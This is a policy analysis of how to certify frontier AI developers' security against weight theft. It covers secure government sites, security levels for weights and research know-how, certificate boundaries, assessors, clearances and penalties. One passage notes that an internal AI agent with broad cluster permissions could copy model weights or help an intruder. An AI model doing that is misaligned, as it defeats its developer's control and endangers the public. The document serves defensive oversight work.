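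Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars but does not give their size, so it is unclear whether this would pay for a site that could train a frontier model. Egan cites Anthropic's estimate that developing a single frontier model in 2028 will take 5 gigawatts of power. The timetable also looks short, since EO 14141 allowed almost three years to get ordinary data centers running on federal land, and that schedule did not include a feasibility study or pilots. No public federal program or budget for an SL5 site appears to exist, although parts of NIST's work resemble the early steps Nevo recommends.

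The laboratory model has its own risks. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that close work between the laboratories and AI companies makes a theft more damaging and gives hackers more places to attack. A site that held several developers' models would be an especially attractive target, and one corrupt employee there might gain access to more than one company's weights.

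| Proposal or project | Does it protect agencies' secret data? | Does it protect developers' own weights? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan's data centers | Yes | Only copies held there | No finished standard |
| NIST's SP 800-239 | Only if the responsible officials adopt it | Yes, if developers choose to follow it | First draft |
| CoreWeave and Leidos's cloud | Yes | Only copies held there | Announced |
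| EO 14141 | Not its main purpose | Yes, at leased sites | Revoked |
| Nevo's pilot sites | Yes | In an emergency, after training | Proposed |
| Nevo's full-scale sites | Yes | Yes, for models trained and kept there | Proposed |

### What about the copies outside?

A few secure sites could hold only a small part of the industry. Egan expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, so a 5-gigawatt site would account for at most a tenth of that. Developers would keep most of their models elsewhere, and thieves would look for them there. Nevo's own list of attack methods includes finding other, less secure copies.

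Sites that only run models do almost nothing to prevent the theft of weights, because a thief can get the same weights somewhere easier to break into. They do protect the agency's documents, which is a good reason to build them.

Nevo would also use the pilot sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out after training to need more protection. But the weights would already have spent weeks or months on an ordinary training cluster, where a thief might have copied them. Moving them would help only if the developer also deleted every other copy, which for a released model would mean withdrawing it from customers.

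A training site is much more useful. If a developer trained a new model there and kept it there, no copy would exist under weaker security until the developer released the model. The protection would last longest for models that a developer uses only for its own research or builds specially for the government. But a training site is the most expensive part of Nevo's plan and comes last.

Supporters of government sites can reply that the first few would make the rest of the industry easier to secure. Chip makers have little reason to add expensive protections without a customer, and a government building program would give them one. Once the protected hardware existed, commercial developers could buy it too. A researcher at IAPS, another think tank, wrote in response to the Action Plan that DARPA urgently needed to fund research on AI security, particularly on hardware and the supply chain.

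The sites would also provide evidence, which nobody has now, about what it takes to stop a foreign state. RAND's experts disagreed deeply on this question. In Nevo's plan, government teams would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords to attack AI systems. Commercial testers cannot fully imitate such attacks. A pilot site that withstood several of them would be a much better basis for a standard than expert opinion. However, the government would have to share the results with developers, and it would probably want to classify many of them.

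Even then, a site that does no training would test only part of what a developer needs. Some of the SL5 standard's hardest problems, such as screening training data and spreading a training run over several sites, arise only in training. These would have to wait for the full-scale sites.

Government spending could make secure chips and shielded racks cheaper, but a developer that used them would still have to restrict its staff and slow down its research. If developers neglect security because their rivals do, as Nevo's account of competition suggests, cheaper equipment will persuade only some of them to improve it. Nevo leaves open whether the government should eventually require SL5, offer incentives for it or let developers decide.

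## What should a certificate cover?

Anyone who wants to require SL5, or any lower level, must decide which assets (machines, files and people) lie inside the authorization boundary and which developers or models need a certificate.

An invented developer, Marlow, helps compare the options. Marlow trained its best model on a cluster in Texas, where 40 engineers have administrator access. The cluster holds the finished weights and a dozen checkpoints (copies saved during training). At a research office in San Francisco, 300 people write code and run experiments. Two cloud companies, with 80 administrators between them, each serve the model to customers from three data centers. A data contractor employs 500 people who write and grade example answers for training.

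### The weights and the machines that read them

The narrowest boundary contains the weights and every machine that reads them. Marlow has such machines in seven places (the Texas cluster and the six cloud data centers), and 120 people run them. Since few people need to read the weights in full, Marlow can put them behind an interface that makes them hard to copy, as RAND suggests.

A certificate has to cover the weights everywhere they go. If Marlow's certificate covered only the machines Marlow owns, it would leave out six of the seven places. Marlow can't secure a cloud company's building itself, so the cloud companies would need certificates too, or would have to let Marlow's assessor in. The certificate also has to cover checkpoints, because one from near the end of training is almost as good as the finished model.

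A thief who broke into the San Francisco office would find no weights, but would find Marlow's source code, experiment results and plans for its next model. The thief might also be able to get into the cluster from the office, because researchers send code to the cluster all day. An assessor would review that connection but not the researchers' laptops. Marlow would therefore need strict rules on what code can enter the cluster, like the SL5 standard's rule that code in weight enclaves must be signed.

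A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The rival could collect Marlow's answers by posing as an ordinary customer. A boundary around Marlow's machines would not prevent this, because Marlow sells the answers.

### The whole research environment

A wider boundary adds the research office, its laptops and code, and the contractor's grading platform, and it contains all 920 people. The SL5 Task Force takes roughly this view. Its list of critical assets includes research and software that could help an adversary develop similar abilities. The list also includes model inputs, which someone could poison, and outputs, which someone could use for distillation.

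This boundary closes the route through the laptops and protects better against tampering. But applying the same rules everywhere inside it would be wasteful. The contractor's 500 workers never see the weights, so vetting them as strictly as the Texas engineers would cost a lot for little benefit. Marlow could instead leave the contractor outside the boundary and screen everything it sends, as the SL5 standard requires for all outside data, although the available detectors are unreliable.

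The Task Force also lets developers apply different parts of ICD 705 depending on the threat. A developer worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys would follow a different set of rules from one also worried about sabotage or theft of its methods. Both could claim SL5 for quite different buildings, so a certificate should state which threats it covers.

### The know-how to build the next model

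Someone who stole Marlow's weights could run its model but would still need Marlow's methods, or equally good ones, to build the next model. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission on China that China may want to steal algorithms and "tacit knowledge for training" as well as weights. Section 1513 also lists development methods among the components that the Pentagon must protect.

RAND has extended its five security levels to this kind of knowledge. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. They consulted 20 experts and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five categories of attacker as SL1 to SL5. A developer first secures its weights to a suitable level and then adds the measures for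 insights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and their own non-disclosure agreements; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Cryptographic separation between compartments; soundproof rooms; rules on foreign travel; remote work only from approved places |
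| ISL5 | No remote work; nobody in more than one top compartment; government-cleared staff or an equivalent; living quarters on site |

A compartment is a group of people and files that the developer keeps apart from the rest. Compartments are the main defense in this scheme because know-how is hard to confine. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of these. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, a developer keeps weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks. It can't confine an idea to servers when its researchers need that idea for their work.

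The most valuable ideas can also be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop thought someone could have given away the attention mechanism, the central idea in the design of today's language models, in a casual conversation at a party. Six of the report's 44 attack methods are specific to insights. They include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation and approaching former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one compartment's work to another.

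Stolen know-how is less useful to most thieves than stolen weights, because using a training method takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A foreign state may have all three, and a good method can improve every model it trains afterwards. But some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them, and restricting a whole company to protect those would make little sense.

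| Boundary | Where Marlow's certificate applies | People inside | What a thief could still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Texas cluster and six cloud data centers | 120 | Code, experiments and plans at the office; the contractor's data; answers bought as a customer |
| Research environment | The same, plus the office and the contractor's platform | 920 | What staff say outside work or take to a new job; answers bought as a customer |
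| Know-how | The same, plus homes, phones and business trips | 920, plus executives and others who know the methods | What former staff remember; methods that outsiders can infer from the model; answers bought as a customer |

The know-how boundary would be very hard to certify because an assessor can't confirm that an idea has stayed inside a building, as they could with a file. RAND takes no position on which insights deserve protection, so Marlow would have to write its own list and show the assessor its most valuable secrets. AI research often advances by combining ideas, but at ISL5 researchers could no longer combine ideas from different top compartments. RAND's experts broadly agreed that such measures were burdensome but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

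A single grade for all of this would hide too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. A certificate could report separate grades. The grade for weights should come first, because an assessor can test it and because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them.

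### Which models need a certificate?

A certificate needs a rule, or trigger, that determines which models it must cover. The proposals use four triggers: the amount of computation used in training, government use, a capability threshold set by the developer, and a capability threshold set by the government.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. RAND's mandatory plan, for example, puts models above 10^26 operations in its top tier. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know before training whether a model will cross it, because they have to reserve the chips in advance, so they can prepare a secure cluster. A capability test can't give a firm answer until the model exists, and by then the weights may have spent months on a poorly protected cluster.

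A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly, however. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many, and stay well under the threshold.

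Distillation makes this worse. Suppose Marlow trains a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of its best model's output. Training would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The small model might keep most of the large one's skill at a dangerous task such as hacking. It would also be easier to steal, because at two bytes per weight it would take up 100 gigabytes. Copying it out through a one-megabit-per-second cap would take about nine days, compared with 93 for a terabyte. A compute rule should therefore cover any model that a developer distills from a covered one, at least until tests show that the distilled model is harmless.

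Under SecureAI, **government use** of a model triggers certification. This rule is easy to apply and covers the models where tampering would do the government most harm, but it misses every model before its first sale. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* reports that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the government should prioritize helping to protect these models.

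**The developer's own threshold** is the SL5 Task Force's choice. Each organization decides which capabilities make a model covered. The developer can test its models during training, knows about the unreleased ones and can consider any kind of danger. But a developer that finds the security rules expensive has a reason to set the threshold high, and two developers with equally dangerous models may set different ones. This is acceptable in a voluntary standard, but a legal requirement could hardly let companies decide whether it applies to them.

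The federal government already has a threshold for identifying frontier models, although not for security certificates. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It sets no rules for how developers protect their weights, but a certification program could use its list of covered models.

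That list would include a small, cheap model with dangerous hacking skills. It would omit a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, and any model its developer chose not to submit.

Secrecy is another problem, because a developer can't plan a shielded building around a threshold it hasn't seen. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI policy, says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

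The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, test which models count as frontier. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in the answer. Agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, and it would not help with planning unless the government also published the threshold.

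The table shows how the four triggers apply to five of Marlow's models, assuming that the first three models are skilled at hacking and that Marlow sets its own thresholds honestly.

| Model | More than 10^26 operations | Government use | Marlow's threshold | Government's cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model, which agencies use | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if Marlow submits it |
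| Its larger, unreleased successor | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered if Marlow submits it |
| Small model distilled from the successor | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered if Marlow submits it |
| Large video generator with little potential for harm | Covered | Missed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mid-sized biology model that could help design a pathogen | Missed | Missed | Covered | Missed |

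Marlow's own threshold is always right, but only because Marlow is assumed to be honest. A program that can't assume honesty could combine two triggers. Planned computation would determine which models need protection from the start of training. Later, capability tests for biology as well as hacking would extend that requirement to dangerous small models and lift it from harmless large ones.

### Models and clusters that keep changing

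An authorization covers a particular system, and frontier developers change their systems often. In one spring, Marlow might release a new model, add a data hall in Texas and replace one of its cloud partners. The new model can fall under the authorization for the machines it runs on, but the other two changes put weights on machines that no assessor has examined.

If the authorization lists individual machines, Marlow will have to amend it constantly. The boundary could instead be a rule that weights may go only to machines that meet certain conditions. Marlow's weight store could require the proof of identity and firmware that the SL5 standard requires from chips, and refuse any machine that failed. Marlow could then add machines without amending the authorization, although an assessor would still have to visit a new site before any weights arrived.

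Capabilities change too, since developers can make an existing model much more capable by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools and prompts. A model that fell below a threshold in March might exceed it by September, so someone has to repeat the tests.

The government might not be able to test models as fast as developers release them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem about a proposal for mandatory federal evaluations before release, which would let a developer release a model if the evaluators missed a deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would have force only if the evaluators had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. A security program could avoid this weakness by treating each new model above the compute threshold as covered until someone has tested it. A slow evaluator would then leave a harmless model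 overprotected for a while, which is a much smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous one exposed.

### Models with public weights

A certificate against theft is pointless for a model whose weights anyone can download, and RAND left such models out of its study. These models should be exempt only from the day of publication, because the developer can change its mind until then. Even after publication, the developer may still have secrets to protect, such as the methods behind the model or a larger model from which it was distilled.

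The White House's review reportedly exempts open models as well (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the exemption applies to those from US companies. The exemption makes less sense in a review than in a security program, because the review is the government's last chance to object before the weights are public and nobody can recall them. It would also create a problem for a certification program that borrowed the government's list. If Marlow planned to publish its small distilled model, the model would not appear on the list, and Marlow would have no duty to protect the weights even while they were still secret.

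## Who could assess a developer, and with what clearance?

Whatever boundary Marlow chooses, somebody has to test the systems inside it. Private firms do this routinely for ordinary FedRAMP certificates. The testing is much harder if the certificate is supposed to show that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the weights.

The best information about how those services break in is classified. Without access to it, an assessor can confirm that Marlow has installed every listed control, but can only guess whether the controls would stop such an attacker. Assessors with access may not be free to explain the results to Marlow.

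The assessor also learns exactly where the weights are poorly protected. A thief could use the finished report as instructions, so whoever stores it needs security about as good as the developer's. Giving outsiders access is also a risk. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor.

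Doing without outside assessors is also unattractive, because outsiders currently have no reliable way to judge whether developers' security claims are accurate (Brundage et al., 2026). As a sensible precaution, assessors could work on the developer's premises, use its machines and leave their notes there.

### The candidates

| Assessor | Access | Knowledge of state attackers | Capacity | Main conflict of interest |
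|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Whatever its contract allows | Mostly from public sources | Many firms, but few that know AI clusters | The developer pays |
| Pentagon's CMMC assessors | Contractors' networks | Some, mainly for ordinary networks | Small government staff | The Pentagon wants the model soon |
| NSA and CISA test teams | By agreement with the developer | Classified intelligence | Short of staff | The NSA might test against its own guidance |
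| Intelligence-community accreditors | Places that hold an agency's secrets | Classified intelligence | Tied to their agencies' own needs | The agency wants to use the facility |
| Resident federal examiners | Full, all year | Depends on their clearances | No teams yet | They may grow close to the staff |
| Developer's security chief | Full | Little without a clearance | Available at once | Grades his or her own work |

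Private firms are the easiest to hire and know the federal control catalogue well, but they have less guidance on measures specific to weights. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance, including SP 800-53. They found no detailed standard for several of the most critical measures, such as exercises in which a team tries to copy the weights out, or the four independent layers of security. Two competent firms could therefore test the same cluster for SL4 and reach different results.

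A private firm also depends on the developer for its fee. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's June blueprint for federal AI law, Khan (2026) mentions two standard remedies: rotating the assessors and having someone other than the developer select them.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter that sets stricter conditions. It says a developer may not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. The letter is about AI risks in general, but the rule on other business would matter especially in security, where the firm that tests a cluster may also want to sell products or advice to the cluster's owner. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent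 AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund assessors, which could end their dependence on developers' fees.

The Pentagon's own assessors, who handle CMMC Level 3, work for the Defense Contract Management Agency and take no money from the companies they inspect. But CMMC does not cover a cluster that holds only the company's own models, so they could not assess Marlow's under it. The July halt to CMMC also suspended the requirement for their assessments.

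The government's red teams are the strongest candidates for testing against foreign states. A red team tests a system by trying to break in. The NSA, the military services and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) all have such teams. According to Mitch and colleagues, some of them use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of countries such as China and Russia. Their tests can also last longer than commercial ones, which typically take two or three months. CISA's team once spent eight months on a single civilian agency. Government teams have also worked on the isolated networks that hold secrets, which resemble the weight enclaves in the SL5 standard.

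These teams struggle to hire and keep staff, and government cuts in early 2025 reduced CISA's teams. Developers may also refuse to let them in, for fear of exposing trade secrets, disrupting their work or attracting more government scrutiny. RAND suggests starting with "purple teaming", in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders, who can watch each step. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes another voluntary first step, in which the NSA's AI Security Center would help developers and data centers that hold frontier weights to detect and analyze threats.

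The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for identifying covered frontier models and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The same objection would apply if the NSA tested developers' security against the guidance Congress has told it to write.

The federally funded research centers that the federation would use to assess models would also be good candidates to test a training cluster. They do not depend on developers for money, and they already have secure facilities and Pentagon contracts.

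The intelligence agencies' accreditors already inspect secure rooms, so they would be well suited to inspecting an SL5 building. But they accredit places that hold an agency's secrets. Marlow's cluster holds none, so no agency would have a reason to send them.

Marlow's own security chief could start assessing the company's defenses immediately, without revealing anything to outsiders. The SL5 standard takes this approach for secure rooms. But the chief would be judging defenses he or she helped design, for an employer with a release date to meet. The assessment would be useful as a first check but weak evidence for anyone outside the company.

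### Examiners who stay

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes that federal examiners work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. It cites federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants as precedents and notes that the Defense Contract Management Agency stations staff in weapons factories.

The examiners would have full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while the developer builds a model, and test whether those safeguards suit the model's risk and protect the model from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. To give the examiners a standard, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level.

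Resident examiners would suit a company that changes as fast as Marlow. An annual assessor might miss a new data hall for months, but a resident examiner could inspect it before any weights arrived. A resident examiner would also notice if staff routinely ignored a rule that seemed adequate as written.

The proposal doesn't specify the number of examiners, their budget or their clearance rules. Its penalties mostly concern AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and it describes no power to halt a training run whose weights are poorly protected. Examiners who work beside the same engineers for years may also start to see problems as the company does, so the government would probably need to rotate examiners.

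Full access also adds unnecessary risk, because a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit an examiner just as it would an employee. Examiners rarely need to read the weights to check whether someone could steal them, although they do need access to the model to check whether it refuses dangerous requests. To assess security, they could inspect the logs, configurations and doors, and watch a test that uses a dummy file the same size as the weights.

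A private version of this idea has already started. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but wrote that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo Research, one of the four, had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions.

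These assessors mostly study how models behave and how companies supervise them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for example, recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. Permissions matter for theft because an agent with broad access to a cluster could copy weights or help an intruder do so. But these assessments do not test the whole building and network.

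GovAI also argues that assessors who work inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security controls. This would help weight security too, since the most sensitive findings would not have to leave the company's premises.

Private assessors also need the government's trust if their findings are to count toward a federal certificate. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Federal examiners would avoid this objection, though a change of administration could raise doubts about their independence too.

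### How a company gets a clearance

The government could send cleared assessors into an uncleared company, but they would have difficulty explaining a finding that depended on classified information. They could discuss such a finding only with people who had clearances and a need to know, and usually only in an approved place.

The industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, governs how companies get access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency administers it for the Pentagon and many other agencies. The main requirements are:

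1. A federal agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor the applicant. A company cannot apply on its own. The sponsor has to show a legitimate need for classified access, which normally comes from a contract.
2. The company must exist under US law, operate in the United States or its territories and have a record of honest dealing.
3. The company must disclose its foreign interests, such as foreign shareholders with 5 percent or more, foreign directors, debts and income. If these could give a foreign party control or influence, the government may require safeguards. They range from a board resolution to an arrangement in which cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares.
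4. Key managers need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. They include the senior executive, the facility security officer and the official responsible for insider threats. The company can formally exclude some other executives and directors from classified information.
5. The company signs a security agreement. If it will keep classified material on site, the government must also approve its arrangements for storing it.
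6. Employees who need access for their work then go through their own investigations. Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance. In rare cases, a non-citizen with special expertise can receive a limited authorization, which does not extend to Top Secret.

Suppose a foreign wealth fund owns 8 percent of Marlow, and Marlow has no classified work and 40 engineers in Texas, 15 of whom are not US citizens.

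Marlow cannot get past the first step because it has no government contract to support its request to learn how foreign services might attack its training cluster. A classified contract for unrelated work would give Marlow a sponsor, but would not automatically entitle it to intelligence about those threats. The rule also covers a Homeland Security program that shares classified information with critical infrastructure companies. This might be a better route, but the government has not designated data centers as critical infrastructure.

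If Marlow found a sponsor, the wealth fund's stake would not necessarily disqualify it. The government would assess what influence the stake gave the fund, and might spend months agreeing on safeguards with Marlow. A chief executive without US citizenship would be a more serious obstacle, because the senior executive must hold a clearance.

Even with a facility clearance, Marlow would have 15 engineers who could not hear the classified findings. If one of them ran the software that schedules jobs on the cluster, and the assessors found a vulnerability in it, Marlow's cleared staff might have to order a repair without explaining why. Marlow could give the engineer's role to a citizen, but it might lose the person who understood the software best.

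Private assessors face the same rule. A firm that wants to use classified intelligence needs its own facility clearance and therefore a sponsor. If Marlow hires the firm, the work is an ordinary commercial contract, which doesn't establish a classified need. A contract with an agency to assess Marlow can establish that need, and the firm would not depend on Marlow for its fee.

### Ways around classification

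The government could publish an unclassified standard specifying what Marlow should build, and keep a classified annex listing the attacks assessors should try. The public SL5 standard shows that much of this is possible. For example, a builder can order the right materials to meet its 100-decibel shielding requirement without knowing how far away a particular foreign service can pick up a signal.

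But the annex must not contain surprises. If it required 120 decibels, Marlow could spend years on a building and then fail because of a requirement it could not read. The public standard would have to be strict enough to cover the current classified threats, and the government would have to revise it openly when those threats changed.

Cleared assessors could instead report only whether the developer passed or failed. This would protect intelligence sources and give Marlow's customers what they need. It would be much less useful to Marlow, which has weights at seven sites and would not know which sites to repair. Assessors could report a result for each site and each control, but the pattern of failures might then reveal something about the methods they used.

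A declassified summary would often work better. Intelligence agencies call this a "tearline" because the text below the line omits sensitive sources. Mitch and colleagues recommend tearlines for sharing warnings with developers, and assessors could also use them for test results. Assessors might tell Marlow in a summary that an attacker could reach the cluster from the office network through the job scheduler, without revealing how a foreign service had discovered the flaw. Marlow's non-citizen engineers could read the summary and fix the flaw.

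Some flaws would be harder to describe. If a flaw were in a widely used product and an American agency were exploiting it abroad, even a vague summary might give the secret away. The government would then have to choose between Marlow's security and its own operation.

Clearances also affect the vetting of developers' staff, because the private checks in the SL5 standard cannot include a search of government files. RAND describes three ways the government could help with this vetting.

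The government could extend full clearances to researchers whose work it considers important to the nation, even without a federal contract. This would subject them to continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records. But it would exclude non-citizens and add to a backlog of investigations.

Alternatively, the government could run only selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and share the findings with the developer. No one would receive a clearance, so the checks might cover foreign nationals. The agency conducting them would first need new legal authority and procedures.

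The simplest option is name screening. Marlow would send an agency the names of people seeking access to the weights, and the agency would answer pass or fail. Chemical plants once had to submit names for similar screening against a terrorism watchlist, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. Port workers still go through identity, criminal and terrorism checks.

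A pass-or-fail result works better for people than for clusters, because Marlow mainly needs to decide whether to give someone access. But it is harsher on the person, who may fail because of an outdated record and be unable to find out why. A fair program would need to let people appeal to someone who could see the file. Screening would also miss a spy who was not in the government's records and an employee who needed money.

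### Too few assessors

Changing the clearance rules would not by itself produce enough qualified assessors. Khan found that OpenAI's blueprint assumes a pool of qualified third-party auditors for frontier AI that does not meaningfully exist. The blueprint asks CAISI to certify assessors and help build the field, but the methods and the certification process also have to be developed. Khan is discussing audits in general, including tests for dangerous abilities. Weight security has one advantage because existing assessors already know many of the ordinary controls.

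Khan notes that the government lacks usable clearances and data-sharing arrangements for bringing classified expertise into model evaluation. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its staff would need clearances and a way to receive material from the intelligence agencies. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the shortage of experts to limit it more than computing power will. Many of the best candidates work for frontier developers, which pay more. If CAISI hires them, it will need rules on which companies they can assess and how soon they can return to a developer.

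Khan questions whether the country needs a large private market of assessors. FedRAMP uses private assessors because the government could not handle the volume of cloud services alone. But there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

Testing five developers could still require many people. If each test took eight months, as CISA's exercise did, testing all five once a year would require 40 team-months, or four teams working almost continuously. That seems manageable for a national security program, but the teams would have to come from agencies that are already short of staff. Nevo's proposal for quarterly attacks would require more teams or much shorter tests.

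The assessors would also have to keep learning. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Walls and locks change slowly, but a team that tested Marlow in January might find new chips, new software and far more AI agents on the cluster by December.

Khan considers a mix of government and private assessment reasonable if the number of models and internal deployments grows. The number of sites is another reason to use both. Marlow keeps weights at seven sites, so five similar developers would have up to 35. Private firms already assess commercial clouds for FedRAMP, so they could check the access lists, locks and routine controls at most of these sites. The government's red teams could then concentrate on the clusters where developers train new models and on the connections into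 them.

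## Should certification be voluntary, a contract condition or a legal duty?

Marlow has little to gain from letting any of these assessors in. Strict security costs money and slows research, while most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Different proposals are meant to change these incentives through the developer's reputation, its sales to the government, a permission it wants, or a law that applies to it regardless.

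| What moves the developer | Examples | Developers it reaches | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The SL5 standard; RAND's industry-run plan | Those that join | Embarrassment |
| Federal sales | SecureAI; section 1513 | Those that sell to the government | Lost contracts |
| A permission | The 2025 rule on AI exports; EO 14141's land leases | Those that want to export weights or build on federal land | The permission |
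| Statute | RAND's mandatory plan | Every developer of large enough models | Fines, or an order to stop training |

Broad coverage matters more for preventing theft than for preventing tampering. A saboteur who wants to corrupt the model an agency uses has to attack that model's developer, so a rule for government suppliers covers the companies that saboteur would target. A thief who wants any frontier model can choose the developer with the weakest defenses, which may be one outside the certification scheme.

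### RAND's mandatory plan

RAND calls its mandatory plan SAFE-AI. Mitch and colleagues outline an act of Congress that would turn CAISI into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute, still inside the Commerce Department. A five-member board, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would decide major enforcement and policy questions. Developers would report the size of their training runs through a secure portal, and that size would determine their duties.

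| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 | A security plan against state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | A security plan that meets the basic controls, and a yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10^23 | Registering the model, meeting the basic controls and certifying its own compliance |

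The basic controls would come from NIST's AI security standards once those exist, and RAND suggests setting them at about SL3. Tier 1 adds rules that state a result and leave the method to the developer, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights. Such a rule would let Marlow choose defenses that fit its cluster, but it would be much harder for an assessor to test than a list of controls.

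The lower tiers reach too far. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens can run on a good laptop, but training it takes about 7 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb, which would put it in Tier 2. A university that trained an even smaller model would have to register it and, under RAND's suggestion, defend it against criminal syndicates. The board could raise the thresholds and would probably have to do so quickly.

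The reporting rules are better. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and RAND's examples include unauthorized access and the removal of data. Marlow would have to report a theft from its Texas cluster even if the cluster held no government data, which FedRAMP's rules may not require. It would also file quarterly reports on lesser events, such as attempted break-ins, with figures on how fast it detected and responded to them.

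Inspectors would visit sites, interview engineers and executives, and compare what they found with the written security plan. NSA or CISA teams could carry out the penetration tests. Employees could report violations confidentially, and the law would forbid retaliation. These reports could be very useful in an AI company, where engineers know which security rules their colleagues ignore.

### Fines and other penalties

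A developer that failed an audit would first get a corrective action plan with a deadline, for example 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. But a thief with a 100-megabit connection could copy a terabyte of weights in less than a day, so the regulator would need to require an immediate temporary fix for any critical failure.

Fines would follow if the developer still did not repair the problem.

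| Violation | Examples | Suggested fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents; late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failures; willful negligence; compromise of sensitive systems | From $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until fixed |

RAND would cap total penalties at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. If Marlow had annual revenue of $10 billion, its cap would be $200 million, and daily penalties for a critical violation would reach it after 38 days. After that, the fine would give Marlow no further reason to fix the violation quickly.

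The regulator could also halt training or deployment, which would probably worry Marlow more than the fine because its rivals would keep going. But an order to stop training would not remove the weights already on the cluster, so the regulator should also be able to make Marlow disconnect or move them.

The last penalty RAND lists is publicly naming developers that fail to comply, possibly with a description of the violation. This is risky because thieves could use the information to find weak targets. The regulator should publish the details only after the developer has fixed the weakness.

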